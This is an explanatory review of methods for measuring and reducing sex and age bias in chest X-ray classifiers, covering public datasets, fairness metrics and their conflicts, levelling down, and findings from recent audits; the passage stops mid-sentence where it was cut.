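# Debiasing chest X-ray classifiers by sex and age: methods applied during training and after it

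## Chest X-ray classifiers, debiasing methods and the measures used to compare them

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a radiograph of the chest and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each finding on a list, representing the probability that the finding is present. Typical findings are pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid in the same space) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). There is interest in automating part of the reading because the chest X-ray is the most common imaging study in the world and some countries have very few people trained to read one. Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019).

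A chest X-ray classifier that performs well on average can still perform worse for some groups of patients, and audits have found such differences between women and men and between age groups. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or age, is called the sensitive attribute. Debiasing methods are meant to reduce these differences. Training-time debiasing changes the data, the sample weights or the loss while the classifier is first being trained. Post-hoc debiasing changes the weights, inputs or outputs of a classifier that has already been trained.

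These methods are hard to compare because studies use different datasets, age groups, thresholds and measures. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of eleven algorithms on ten medical-imaging datasets, puts the lack of agreed fairness criteria first among the obstacles.

### From an image to a yes or no

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of small learned filters. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 are two designs that appear repeatedly. Each has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a classification head, the final layer, which turns those numbers into disease scores. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (Mottez, Fay and colleagues, 2025), the DenseNet-121 feature extractor produces 1,024 numbers per image. Some debiasing methods modify only the head.

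Training needs a large set of X-rays with a label for each finding: 1 for present, 0 for absent. Developers usually start from weights that a network acquired on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and shrink the X-rays from roughly 2,000 by 3,000 pixels to a few hundred pixels a side. The network scores a small batch of images, a loss function measures how far the scores lie from the labels, and an optimiser nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For one finding with label y and score s, the standard loss is binary cross-entropy:

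loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

The cross-entropy loss for a diseased image is 0.11 if the network gives it a score of 0.9, and 2.30 if the score is 0.1. For a network with 14 outputs, the loss for each image is the sum of 14 such terms.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained their classifiers in a typical way in *CheXclusion*. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation (tuning on held-out images) and 10% for testing, with no patient in more than one part. They halved the optimiser's step size whenever the validation loss failed to improve over three passes through the training images, and stopped after ten passes without improvement. Because results vary a little with the random seed, they averaged five runs per dataset. A network trained this way is the baseline for measuring debiasing. Many papers call it ERM, for empirical risk minimisation. Its loss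 is averaged over all images and has no term for sex or age.

To turn a score s into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold t, and the classifier flags an image as positive when s ≥ t. There is no natural value for t, so researchers choose it in different ways. Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, pick the value that maximises balanced accuracy (defined below) on held-out data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pick, for each disease, the value with the best F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged patients who are diseased and the share of diseased patients who are flagged. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, use nominal values for illustration and note that a real threshold depends on the application and the clinician's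 preferences. Raising t leads to more missed disease and fewer false alarms, so any measure that counts flagged patients, including a fairness gap, changes with t. Two papers can therefore report different gaps for the same network only because they chose different thresholds.

### Three public datasets

Most experiments on chest X-rays draw on one or more of three collections.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH ChestX-ray14 |
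|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | Stanford Hospital | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda |
| Period | 2011–2016 | October 2002 – July 2017 | 1992–2015 |
| Images | 377,110 | 224,316 | 112,120 |
| Patients | 65,379 | 65,240 | 30,805 |
| Views | frontal and lateral | frontal and lateral | frontal |
| Female patients | 47.8% | 40.6% | 43.5% |
| Patients aged 60 and over | 41% | 55% | 24% |
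| Labelled as having no finding | 33.0% of studies | 8.9% of studies | 53.9% of images |

The sex and age shares are based on counts by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who used slightly fewer MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images than the full releases contain.

The three hospitals see different patients. Johnson and colleagues started from patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, then gathered all of those patients' chest X-rays from the period. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) took studies from both inpatient and outpatient centres. The NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital whose patients volunteer for clinical trials, and a number of its images show advanced lung disease, as AuntMinnie's *NIH releases massive database of chest x-rays* reported. The patients differ most in age. Those aged 80 and over make up 16% of CheXpert but only 1% of the NIH set,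 or about 310 people, so any error rate for the oldest NIH patients rests on very few cases. These differences also make the datasets useful together, because training a classifier on one and testing it on another shows how it performs out-of-distribution, as it would have to in a new hospital. Testing on held-out images from the training source is called in-distribution.

The NIH dataset has two names, ChestX-ray8 and ChestX-ray14. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, first described 108,948 images from 32,717 patients with labels for eight diseases. They then added six more diseases and extracted the labels again, producing ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues still use the older name, writing "Chest-Xray8" for a dataset with 112,120 images and 14 labels.

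In all three datasets, software extracted the training labels from reports that radiologists had written in routine care. The CheXpert labeller looks for mentions of 14 observations in the summary section of a report, uses hand-written rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per observation. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues ran the same labeller alongside a second tool, NegBio, and marked the cases where the two disagreed (*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, 2019). The NIH team used different software and categories, and only eight labels are common to all three datasets.

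In CheXpert's training set, 12.8% of studies have an uncertain label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and only 6.8% have a positive one. Irvin and colleagues tried several ways of handling uncertain labels and found that none was best for every condition. Counting them as positive gave a higher AUC than counting them as negative for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung (0.858 against 0.811), but a lower one for consolidation (0.899 against 0.932). All four estimates are imprecise because the validation set had only 200 studies. Fairness studies tend to count uncertain labels as negative, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues do.

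Wang and colleagues tested the NIH labels on 900 reports that two annotators had marked by hand, and measured precision and recall of 94.4% each. The accuracy of the MIMIC-CXR labels depends heavily on the finding. Compared with a radiologist's reading of 687 reports, the CheXpert rules detected mentions of pneumothorax with an F1 score of 0.97, but reached only 0.53 for "No Finding". Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist reread 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports labelled "No Finding", and the label was correct for 64.1% of them, which is poor for a category that many experiments use as the healthy comparison group. The category also has different definitions in the two datasets. An NIH image counts as free of findings if none of the 14 listed diseases appears, whereas the CheXpert rule requires that no pathology was labelled positive or uncertain. These accuracy checks all compare labels with the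 text of reports, so they cannot detect a radiologist's mistake in reading the image.

Sex and age come from the structured patient record, not from the report. Sex is recorded as male or female. The published MIMIC-CXR reports omit the header with patient information, so Zhang and colleagues took the demographics from MIMIC-IV, a companion database of hospital records.

Studies divide patients into age groups differently. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, compare patients up to 65 with those over 65, while Mottez and colleagues split patients at 70. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues use five bands, with edges at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and Zhang and colleagues use four. An "age gap" in one paper is therefore not the same quantity as an age gap in another. The choice of cutoff also affects how common disease is in each group. With the cutoff at 70, Mottez and colleagues found cardiomegaly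 in 15.4% of older CheXpert patients and 10.3% of younger ones.

### Measures of accuracy and of fairness

Four counts underlie everything that depends on a threshold: diseased patients whom the classifier flags (true positives, TP) or misses (false negatives, FN), and healthy patients whom it flags (false positives, FP) or leaves alone (true negatives, TN). Two rates follow:

- True-positive rate: TPR = TP / (TP + FN), also called sensitivity or recall.
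- False-positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN). Specificity is 1 − FPR.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

If two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the diseased image scores higher in five of the six diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average. The baselines of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues have average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84 across the 14 labels of each dataset.

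Balanced accuracy gives sick and healthy patients equal weight:

Balanced accuracy = ½ (TPR + 1 − FPR)

A useless classifier can have high accuracy when the disease is rare. Pneumothorax has a positive label in 4.1% of MIMIC-CXR studies, so a classifier that never flags it would match about 96% of the labels, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

To define the fairness gaps, let A ∈ {0, 1} be the sensitive attribute, Y the true label, and Ŷ the classifier's decision. Subscripts indicate the group.

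- Demographic-parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 1)|, the difference in the share of patients flagged.
- Equal-opportunity gap = |TPR₀ − TPR₁|, where TPR in each group is P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and A).
- Equalised-odds gap = a combination of |TPR₀ − TPR₁| and |FPR₀ − FPR₁|, which is zero only when both differences are zero.

The third definition is loose because usage varies. Some papers take the larger of the two differences, some the mean and some the sum. Yan and colleagues use the sum in their fine-tuning loss, but they replace the rates with averages of the logarithm of the score, because a yes-or-no decision provides no useful gradient for optimisation.

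Abbreviations also differ between papers. Marcinkevičs and colleagues use "EOD" for the equal opportunity difference, which ignores false positives, but a reader could easily take it for equalised odds. Yan and colleagues use "EO" for equal opportunity and "EOdds" for equalised odds, while *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) uses "DEOdds". The demographic-parity gap is SPD (statistical parity difference) in the first two papers and DPD in the third. Papers also differ in whether they keep the sign of a difference. Marcinkevičs and colleagues keep it, so a value shows which group gets flagged more. With more than two groups, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compare each group's TPR with the median across all groups.

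A gap also conceals the level at which the groups meet. Two groups with equally bad error rates have a gap of zero, and a method can get there by levelling down, that is, by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Worst-group performance guards against this. It is the score, in AUC or any other measure, of the group that the classifier serves least well:

Worst-group AUC = min(AUC₀, AUC₁)

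Zhang and colleagues use this standard to compare classifiers, counting one as fairer than another if its worst group has a lower error. Mottez and colleagues instead report the difference between groups in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC needs no threshold, but it depends on how common the disease is.

### A worked example

Take a test set with 1,000 patients in each of two groups. Disease is twice as common in group A.

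| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 200 | 100 |
| of whom flagged (TP) | 160 | 70 |
| of whom missed (FN) | 40 | 30 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 900 |
| of whom flagged (FP) | 80 | 135 |
| of whom not flagged (TN) | 720 | 765 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Share flagged | 0.240 | 0.205 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.775 |

Every gap follows by subtraction.

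| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic-parity gap | 0.240 − 0.205 | 0.035 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.80 − 0.70 | 0.10 |
| False-positive-rate gap | 0.15 − 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Equalised-odds gap, maximum | larger of 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Equalised-odds gap, mean | (0.10 + 0.05) / 2 | 0.075 |
| Equalised-odds gap, sum | 0.10 + 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Worst-group balanced accuracy | lower of 0.850 and 0.775 | 0.775 |

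Group B has higher rates of both missed disease and false alarms. Yet the demographic-parity gap is the smallest number in the table, because the extra false alarms in group B partly offset its lower prevalence of disease. If disease were as common in B as in A, the classifier would flag 26% of group B and 24% of group A at the same error rates, and the gap would change direction. Demographic parity therefore depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier, which is one reason the measures conflict.

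The three equalised-odds figures describe the same classifier, but a paper would report 0.075 if it used the mean and 0.15 if it used the sum. Equalised-odds values are therefore comparable only within a paper or between papers that use the same formula. The table omits AUC because AUC depends on the full ranking of the scores, and the counts record only which side of the threshold each score fell on.

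### Where each family of methods acts

Debiasing methods differ in what they change, and that largely settles what a hospital must have in hand to use them.

| Acts on | Examples | Needs the original training data? | Needs the patient's attribute at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Resampling, reweighting, targeted augmentation | Yes | No |
| Loss | Regularisation, adversarial training, worst-group weighting | Yes | No |
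| Weights | Fine-tuning, pruning, retraining the head | No; a smaller debiasing set will do | No |
| Inputs | Learned prompts, edited images | No; a labelled set for tuning will do | Usually no |
| Outputs | Flipping or re-thresholding decisions by group | No; a held-out labelled set will do | Yes |

The first two rows are training-time debiasing methods, and the other three are post-hoc. Many papers use the older terms "pre-processing" for changes to the data and "in-processing" for changes to the loss. Marcinkevičs and colleagues use "post-processing" only for methods that treat the network as a black box and edit its predictions, and call changes to a trained network's weights "intra-processing". Yan and colleagues call both post-processing.

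Among the data methods, resampling draws images from the smaller group more often, so that the groups are equal in size, and targeted augmentation adds altered copies of images from groups on which the classifier performs poorly. Among the loss methods, a regulariser adds a penalty when the groups' scores differ. Adversarial training trains a second network to predict the patient's sex or age, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to the group that currently has the highest loss.

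Some methods change the model's weights. Fine-tuning continues training briefly, often with a fairness term in the loss. Pruning deletes the units or weights that contribute most to the gap. Head retraining keeps the feature extractor fixed and fits a new final classifier. Learned prompts are small trainable additions to the input of a frozen model, often a vision-language model (one trained on images paired with text). Output methods change only the decisions. Reject-option classification swaps decisions for the disadvantaged group when the score is close to the threshold, and equalised-odds post-processing changes some decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the group.

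Two methods tested by Zhang and colleagues are exceptions to the table. The "stratified" baseline trains a separate model for each group. Although this is a training-time method, choosing the right model for a new patient requires knowing their group. Just Train Twice trains one model and then a second that puts more weight on the images the first got wrong, and this weighting needs no sensitive attribute. Most other methods need the attribute at some stage, even if not at test time, so the debiasing set must record sex or age for every patient.

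The "No" for original training data means that the method did not need the images used to train the classifier. In the chest X-ray experiments of Yan and colleagues, it did use labelled images from the same hospital. The debiasing set contained 14,950 images for sex and 10,360 for age, all from the validation part of MIMIC-CXR, the dataset on which they had trained the classifier. A clinic that buys a finished classifier from elsewhere may have no such images.

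## Why AUC, demographic parity and equalised odds pull apart

A debiasing method that works as designed can still close one fairness gap while opening another. Much of this conflict arises because prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, differs between groups.

### The prevalence identity

The patients a classifier flags are of two kinds: diseased patients, whom it flags at the true-positive rate, and healthy patients, whom it flags at the false-positive rate. With π for the prevalence in a group,

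Share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Suppose both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, so that the equalised-odds gap is zero. Subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

Demographic-parity gap = |π₀ − π₁| × (TPR − FPR)

for any classifier that does better than chance. The gap therefore grows as the classifier improves. Random flagging gives TPR = FPR and no gap, while a perfect classifier has a gap equal to the whole difference in prevalence. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, state the cost from the other side: if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the shares of patients it gets wrong in the two groups must add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|.

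When the error rates differ as well, the parity gap has three parts. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive the split for whole distributions of scores. For decisions at a threshold it reads

Share₀ − Share₁ = π₀(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − π₀)(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (π₀ − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁)

In the previous section's worked example, with group A as group 0, the three terms are 0.020, −0.040 and 0.055. They sum to the parity gap of 0.035, which is smaller than the prevalence term alone.

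### Age: closing the parity gap by missing more disease

Mottez and colleagues report cardiomegaly prevalences in CheXpert close to 10% in younger patients and 15% in older ones. At exactly those rates, a classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups would flag 26% of younger patients and 29% of older ones. The demographic parity gap is the difference in prevalence multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR, or 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The equalised-odds gap is 0 because both groups have the same TPR and FPR.

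A developer who wants parity could raise the threshold for older patients until the classifier flags only 26% of them. How many more diseased patients it would then miss depends on how the scores are distributed. The last column of the table assumes that the network's raw scores, before it maps them to the range from 0 to 1, follow two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy and one for diseased patients. Under that assumption, the AUC is 0.88.

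| Per 10,000 patients | Younger | Older | Older, threshold raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Diseased and flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 1,151 |
| Diseased and missed | 200 | 300 | 349 |
| Healthy and flagged | 1,800 | 1,700 | 1,449 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Share flagged | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The change removes 300 flags. Of those, 251 were false alarms and 49 were for patients with the disease, so missed cases rise from 300 to 349. The parity gap falls from 0.03 to 0, and the equalised-odds gap rises from 0 to about 0.03. Lowering the threshold for younger patients would also produce parity. On the same assumptions, it would find 28 more cases and produce 272 more false alarms per 10,000 younger patients.

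Some findings have a much steeper age gradient. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) dropped the uncertain labels from their CheXpert data and found pleural effusion in 28.5% of patients up to 40, 38.4% of those aged 41 to 60, and 45.6% of those over 60. With the same TPR and FPR as above, the parity gap between the youngest and oldest bands would be 0.10, even though their error rates were equal.

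### Sex: when the two gaps move together

For several CheXpert findings, prevalence barely differs between women and men. Mottez and colleagues report a prevalence of 39.8% for pleural effusion and 49.5% for lung opacity in both sexes. The third term of the split then vanishes, and the parity gap is a weighted average of the differences in TPR and FPR. It cannot exceed the larger of the two, so a method that removes the equalised-odds gap also removes the parity gap.

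A small demographic parity gap does not imply a small equalised odds gap. If a classifier misses more disease in women and also raises more false alarms among them, its true-positive rate is lower for women and its false-positive rate is higher. These differences partly cancel in the overall rate of positive predictions, so the parity gap can be small even when the differences in error are large. If women receive lower scores than men, whether sick or healthy, both rates are lower for women and the two gaps usually shrink together. A study that reports a fall in both gaps by sex has therefore shown less than it may seem to, because one fall largely implies the other. For age, the two reductions are closer to independent, and a method may have to give up one to achieve the other.

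### Why AUC can stay the same while both gaps change

Moving the decision threshold does not reorder the scores, so AUC stays the same, but each group's TPR and FPR change, and so do the gaps between groups.

A variation on the age example shows how far the measures can diverge. It keeps the same bell curves and prevalences, but every older patient, diseased or healthy, scores 0.3 standard deviations higher than a comparable younger patient. This shift doesn't change the ranking within either group, so both groups still have an AUC of 0.88. The table shows the results at two thresholds, each applied to both groups.

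| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in each group | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| TPR, younger and older | 0.80 and 0.87 | 0.50 and 0.62 |
| FPR, younger and older | 0.20 and 0.29 | 0.05 and 0.08 |
| Demographic-parity gap | 0.121 | 0.072 |
| Equalised-odds gap, maximum | 0.094 | 0.118 |
| Equalised-odds gap, sum | 0.167 | 0.155 |

Raising the threshold cuts the demographic parity gap by two-fifths. Equalised odds gets worse if measured by the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates, but better if measured by their sum. Even with equal AUCs, the classifier misses half of the diseased younger patients and 38% of the older ones at the higher threshold. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern by race on MIMIC-CXR, where Black and white patients had no significant difference in AUC but did differ in recall and specificity at a fixed threshold.

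### The conflict with calibration

A score is calibrated within a group if, among patients in the group with a given score, the proportion who have the disease equals that score. For example, 30% of those who score 0.3 have it. Doctors who act when a patient's risk exceeds a certain level need this property. When prevalence differs between groups, only a perfect classifier can be calibrated within each group and also have equal error rates across groups at every threshold.

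The proof takes a few lines. Let m₁ be the average score of diseased patients and m₀ the average score of healthy ones, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups, as equal error rates at every threshold would require. The average score in a group is then π m₁ + (1 − π) m₀. Calibration requires the average score to equal the prevalence, so

π₀ = π₀ m₁ + (1 − π₀) m₀

π₁ = π₁ m₁ + (1 − π₁) m₀

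Subtracting gives π₀ − π₁ = (π₀ − π₁)(m₁ − m₀). If the prevalences differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every diseased patient must then score 1 and every healthy patient 0. Matsui Smola and Smola credit the result to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and show that no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration, each taken over the full range of scores. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) notes that the earlier proofs also cover approximate versions of the conditions, so allowing a small tolerance does not make them compatible.

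In the age example, the error rates are equal, but 31% of the flagged younger patients have the disease, compared with 41% of the flagged older patients. A clinician who treats flagged patients in both groups alike is therefore acting at two different levels of risk.

Parikh and colleagues measured this trade-off on CheXpert. They enlarged the prevalence difference between the sexes by removing half of the women with the disease, then altered the classifier's internal features in two ways. The first made the features of all women resemble those of all men, which pushes towards demographic parity. The second matched diseased women with diseased men and healthy women with healthy men, which pushes towards equalised odds. The calibration gap below is the difference between the sexes in how far the average score lies from the true prevalence.

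| | AUC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, baseline | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, matched overall | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Edema, matched by disease status | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly, baseline | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cardiomegaly, matched overall | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly, matched by disease status | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

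Both versions lowered AUC by only 0.01 but damaged calibration, so a study that reported only AUC and the two gaps would have shown almost no harm. Matching overall also halved the equalised-odds gap, which the theory does not guarantee. On Dutch census data, where prevalence differed far more, the same approach raised that gap from 0.05 to 0.31. The most likely explanation is that the CheXpert baseline flagged women too rarely even after allowing for their lower prevalence, so making the flagged shares more similar also made the error rates more similar.

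The conflict is weaker for decisions than for scores. Parikh and colleagues point out that a calibrated score can give equal error rates at one chosen threshold. But Zhang and colleagues warn that debiasing for equalised odds usually changes the effective threshold for at least one group, either explicitly or by distorting that group's scores, and that the new threshold is unlikely to match the one a clinical guideline recommends.

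### Levelling down

Any gap between groups can be closed by lowering performance for the group that does better. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the simplest method, which is to replace some predictions with coin tosses. If a coin decided half the cases in the previous section's worked example, the TPRs would fall from 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.65 and 0.60, and the FPRs would rise from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.30 and 0.325. Every gap would halve, but the classifier would perform worse for both groups.

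Real methods produce milder versions of this without anyone intending it. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, attribute this to how developers select models. A parity constraint requires two rates to be equal but does not set their level. Among the many classifiers that satisfy it, developers choose the most accurate. The method of equalising that loses the least accuracy is to change the decisions the classifier was least sure of, raising the rate in the worse-served group and lowering it in the better-served one.

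Their example is a system that underestimates the risk of lung cancer in Black patients. Developers first relabel uncertain "low risk" cases in that group as "high risk", accepting more false alarms to catch more cancers. Once further changes would reduce accuracy too much, they can still narrow the gap by relabelling white patients from high risk to low, but this detects no additional cancers. Raising the threshold in the age example has the same defect. Older patients lose 49 diagnoses, although they do get fewer false alarms, and no additional diagnoses are made in younger patients.

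To rule this out, Franco and colleagues accept a debiasing method only if it narrows the AUC gap and keeps overall AUC within a preset margin of the baseline. This guards against a general collapse, but a small group's performance could still fall considerably without changing overall AUC much. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* goes further and recommends assessing both average performance and the performance of each group, advantaged or disadvantaged.

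### Equal error rates or the best result for the worst-served group

The argument for equal error rates is based on harm to patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* takes missed disease as its main fairness concern because a sick patient whom the classifier labels healthy may wait longer for treatment, for instance by being given lower priority in triage. If the classifier misses disease more often in one group, that group is harmed more, even if average performance is good. Mottez and colleagues add that they know of no evidence that X-rays from some groups are harder to classify, and conclude that a classifier should perform equally well on all groups.

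Zhang and colleagues prefer minimax fairness, which judges a classifier by its performance on the worst-served group. They argue that a classifier that is best by this standard can always be made equal by degrading performance for the other groups, whereas it is much harder to turn an equal classifier into one that is best for its worst-served group. Minimax fairness also avoids the impossibility results because it never requires two rates to match. Their experiments supported this preference, since the penalties that achieved equalised odds made performance worse for every group.

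Zhang and colleagues also think that some gaps should be left alone. Older patients tend to have several conditions at once, which may make their images harder to read. The evidence for this is limited. When eight radiologists read the same CheXpert test images, Mottez and colleagues found that on average 10.0% of them disagreed with the majority for older patients and 8.8% for younger ones. The difference is small, but it is in the direction Zhang and colleagues would expect.

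Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give a more general reason to doubt equal error rates as a target. They find that even the best possible predictor does not generally have the same TPR and FPR in every group. In the settings they analyse, equal rates are assured only if the disease looks the same in both groups, only its prevalence differs, and the model does not use group membership. Chest X-rays are unlikely to meet these conditions, because a network can infer age and sex from the image. If older patients are more often ill, the best predictor will give them higher scores, so their TPR and FPR will both tend to be higher at a shared threshold. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove that the classifier serves any group poorly.

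Worst-group performance is the safer standard for comparing debiasing methods, since levelling down cannot improve it. However, it does not limit inequality, so a method that helps only the better-served group counts as no worse than before. It also depends on the choice of error measure, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In the threshold example above, worst-group AUC is 0.88 whichever threshold the hospital uses, even when the classifier misses half of the diseased younger patients. Worst-group TPR, read alongside the FPR, would show this failure.

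Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a compromise in which every group must reach a minimum rate, such as a minimum recall, and groups already above it are left alone. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* recommends a similar adjustment for under-diagnosed groups where follow-up is low-risk and a person reviews the referrals, because the adjustment increases false positives.

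### Whether to report demographic parity at all

Demographic parity has little clinical meaning as a target for diagnosis. Franco and colleagues treat it only as a supplementary indicator because it depends on prevalence. It is also hard to compare between hospitals, because a classifier's parity gap widens where disease prevalence rises more steeply with age, even if its TPR and FPR stay the same for each group.

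The best case for reporting demographic parity is that it compares the share of patients flagged in each group, which can be measured without disease labels. TPR and FPR are only as reliable as the record of who was ill, and *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* advises against error-rate criteria when that record may be biased. This is a concern for chest X-rays, because Zhang and colleagues found the "No Finding" label least accurate in their oldest patients. A hospital can track the share flagged by sex and age from the first day of use, long before it has confirmed diagnoses. The share flagged also shows how follow-up scans and specialist time are being divided between groups.

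The demographic parity gap is most useful when compared with the gap that prevalence would predict. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* uses demographic parity this way, to check whether a model reproduces known differences in a disorder's prevalence. In the age example, the expected gap is 0.03. An observed gap of 0.10 would suggest that the classifier's error rates differ by age or that the assumed prevalences are wrong. A gap of 0 would suggest that the classifier is under-flagging older patients or over-flagging younger ones.

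## What audits found about sex and age gaps, and what causes them

In an audit, researchers compare a classifier's errors between groups of patients without debiasing it first. Audits of chest X-ray classifiers have found age gaps almost everywhere. Sex gaps are usually smaller, and which sex fares worse depends on the dataset, the finding and the measure. Researchers have proposed several causes, and no single one explains all the gaps.

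### The audits of 2020 and 2021

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on each of MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH, and another on all three combined, using the labels they share. For each finding, they measured the sex gap as the difference in true-positive rate between women and men, and the age gap as the difference between the highest and lowest rates among five age groups.

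The same team's 2021 study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked only at the "No Finding" label. A false positive on that label means a sick patient was labeled as healthy, so the false-positive rate measures missed disease. The last two rows of the table come from this study, and the other rows come from *CheXclusion*.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | Combined |
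|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sex gap in TPR | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.190 | 0.045 |
| Diseases with lower TPR in women | 10 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 8 of 14 | 4 of 7 |
| Average age gap in TPR | 0.245 | 0.270 | 0.413 | 0.215 |
| Ages most often below the median TPR | under 40 | under 40, over 80 | 60–80 | under 20 |
| Sex with more missed disease | women | women | men | women |
| Age band with most missed disease | 0–20 | 20–40 | over 80 | 0–20 |

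In every column, women had the lower true-positive rate on more diseases than men did, but the count was clearly lopsided only in MIMIC-CXR. The age gaps are two to five times as large as the sex gaps, partly because the highest and lowest of five groups lie further apart than two groups do, even when every difference is noise.

The NIH gaps are the largest and probably the least reliable. The NIH test set had 6,373 images, compared with 22,274 for CheXpert and 36,421 for MIMIC-CXR. The NIH age gap for emphysema was 1.00, meaning the classifier caught every case in one age band and none in another, which is hard to believe unless those bands had very few cases. The missed-disease gap also reversed direction in NIH, which the team attributed to the small number of patients over 80, the hospital's selective admissions, and a "No Finding" label that covers different diseases.

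The combined dataset produced the smallest gaps, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that mixing sources dilutes the biases of any one hospital's data collection. But the combined model also covers fewer findings and has a much larger test set, and both differences could shrink the average gap.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer audits include models that learn from X-rays paired with radiology reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, so that a picture and its description receive similar lists of numbers. The resulting model can classify an X-ray without labelled examples by comparing it with the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" and converting the two similarities into a probability.

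On 8,950 test samples from MIMIC-CXR, the six models' average AUC ranged from 0.54 for CXR-CLIP, barely better than chance, to 0.83 for MedCLIP. Performance varied with age in a similar way across the models and seemed to vary less with sex. The estimates for patients aged 18 to 25 are imprecise because few of them had each disease.

One of the six models, CheXzero, appears less fair in Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. On MIMIC-CXR, it missed disease more often in women and in patients aged 18 to 40. Among women, the rate of missed disease was about 20 percentage points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. On PadChest, a Spanish dataset, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that CheXzero detected reasonably well. The gap in missed disease between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31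 of these findings, and the gap between the youngest adults and patients over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45.

The two studies are compatible. Sourget and colleagues used measures that need no threshold, whereas Yang and colleagues counted errors at one. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found the same split on a much larger scale, in an audit of 117 chest X-ray models. When it compared patients within the same hospital, the average sex difference in AUC was not significant in any model. The sex difference in false-positive rate was significant in most models on some datasets:

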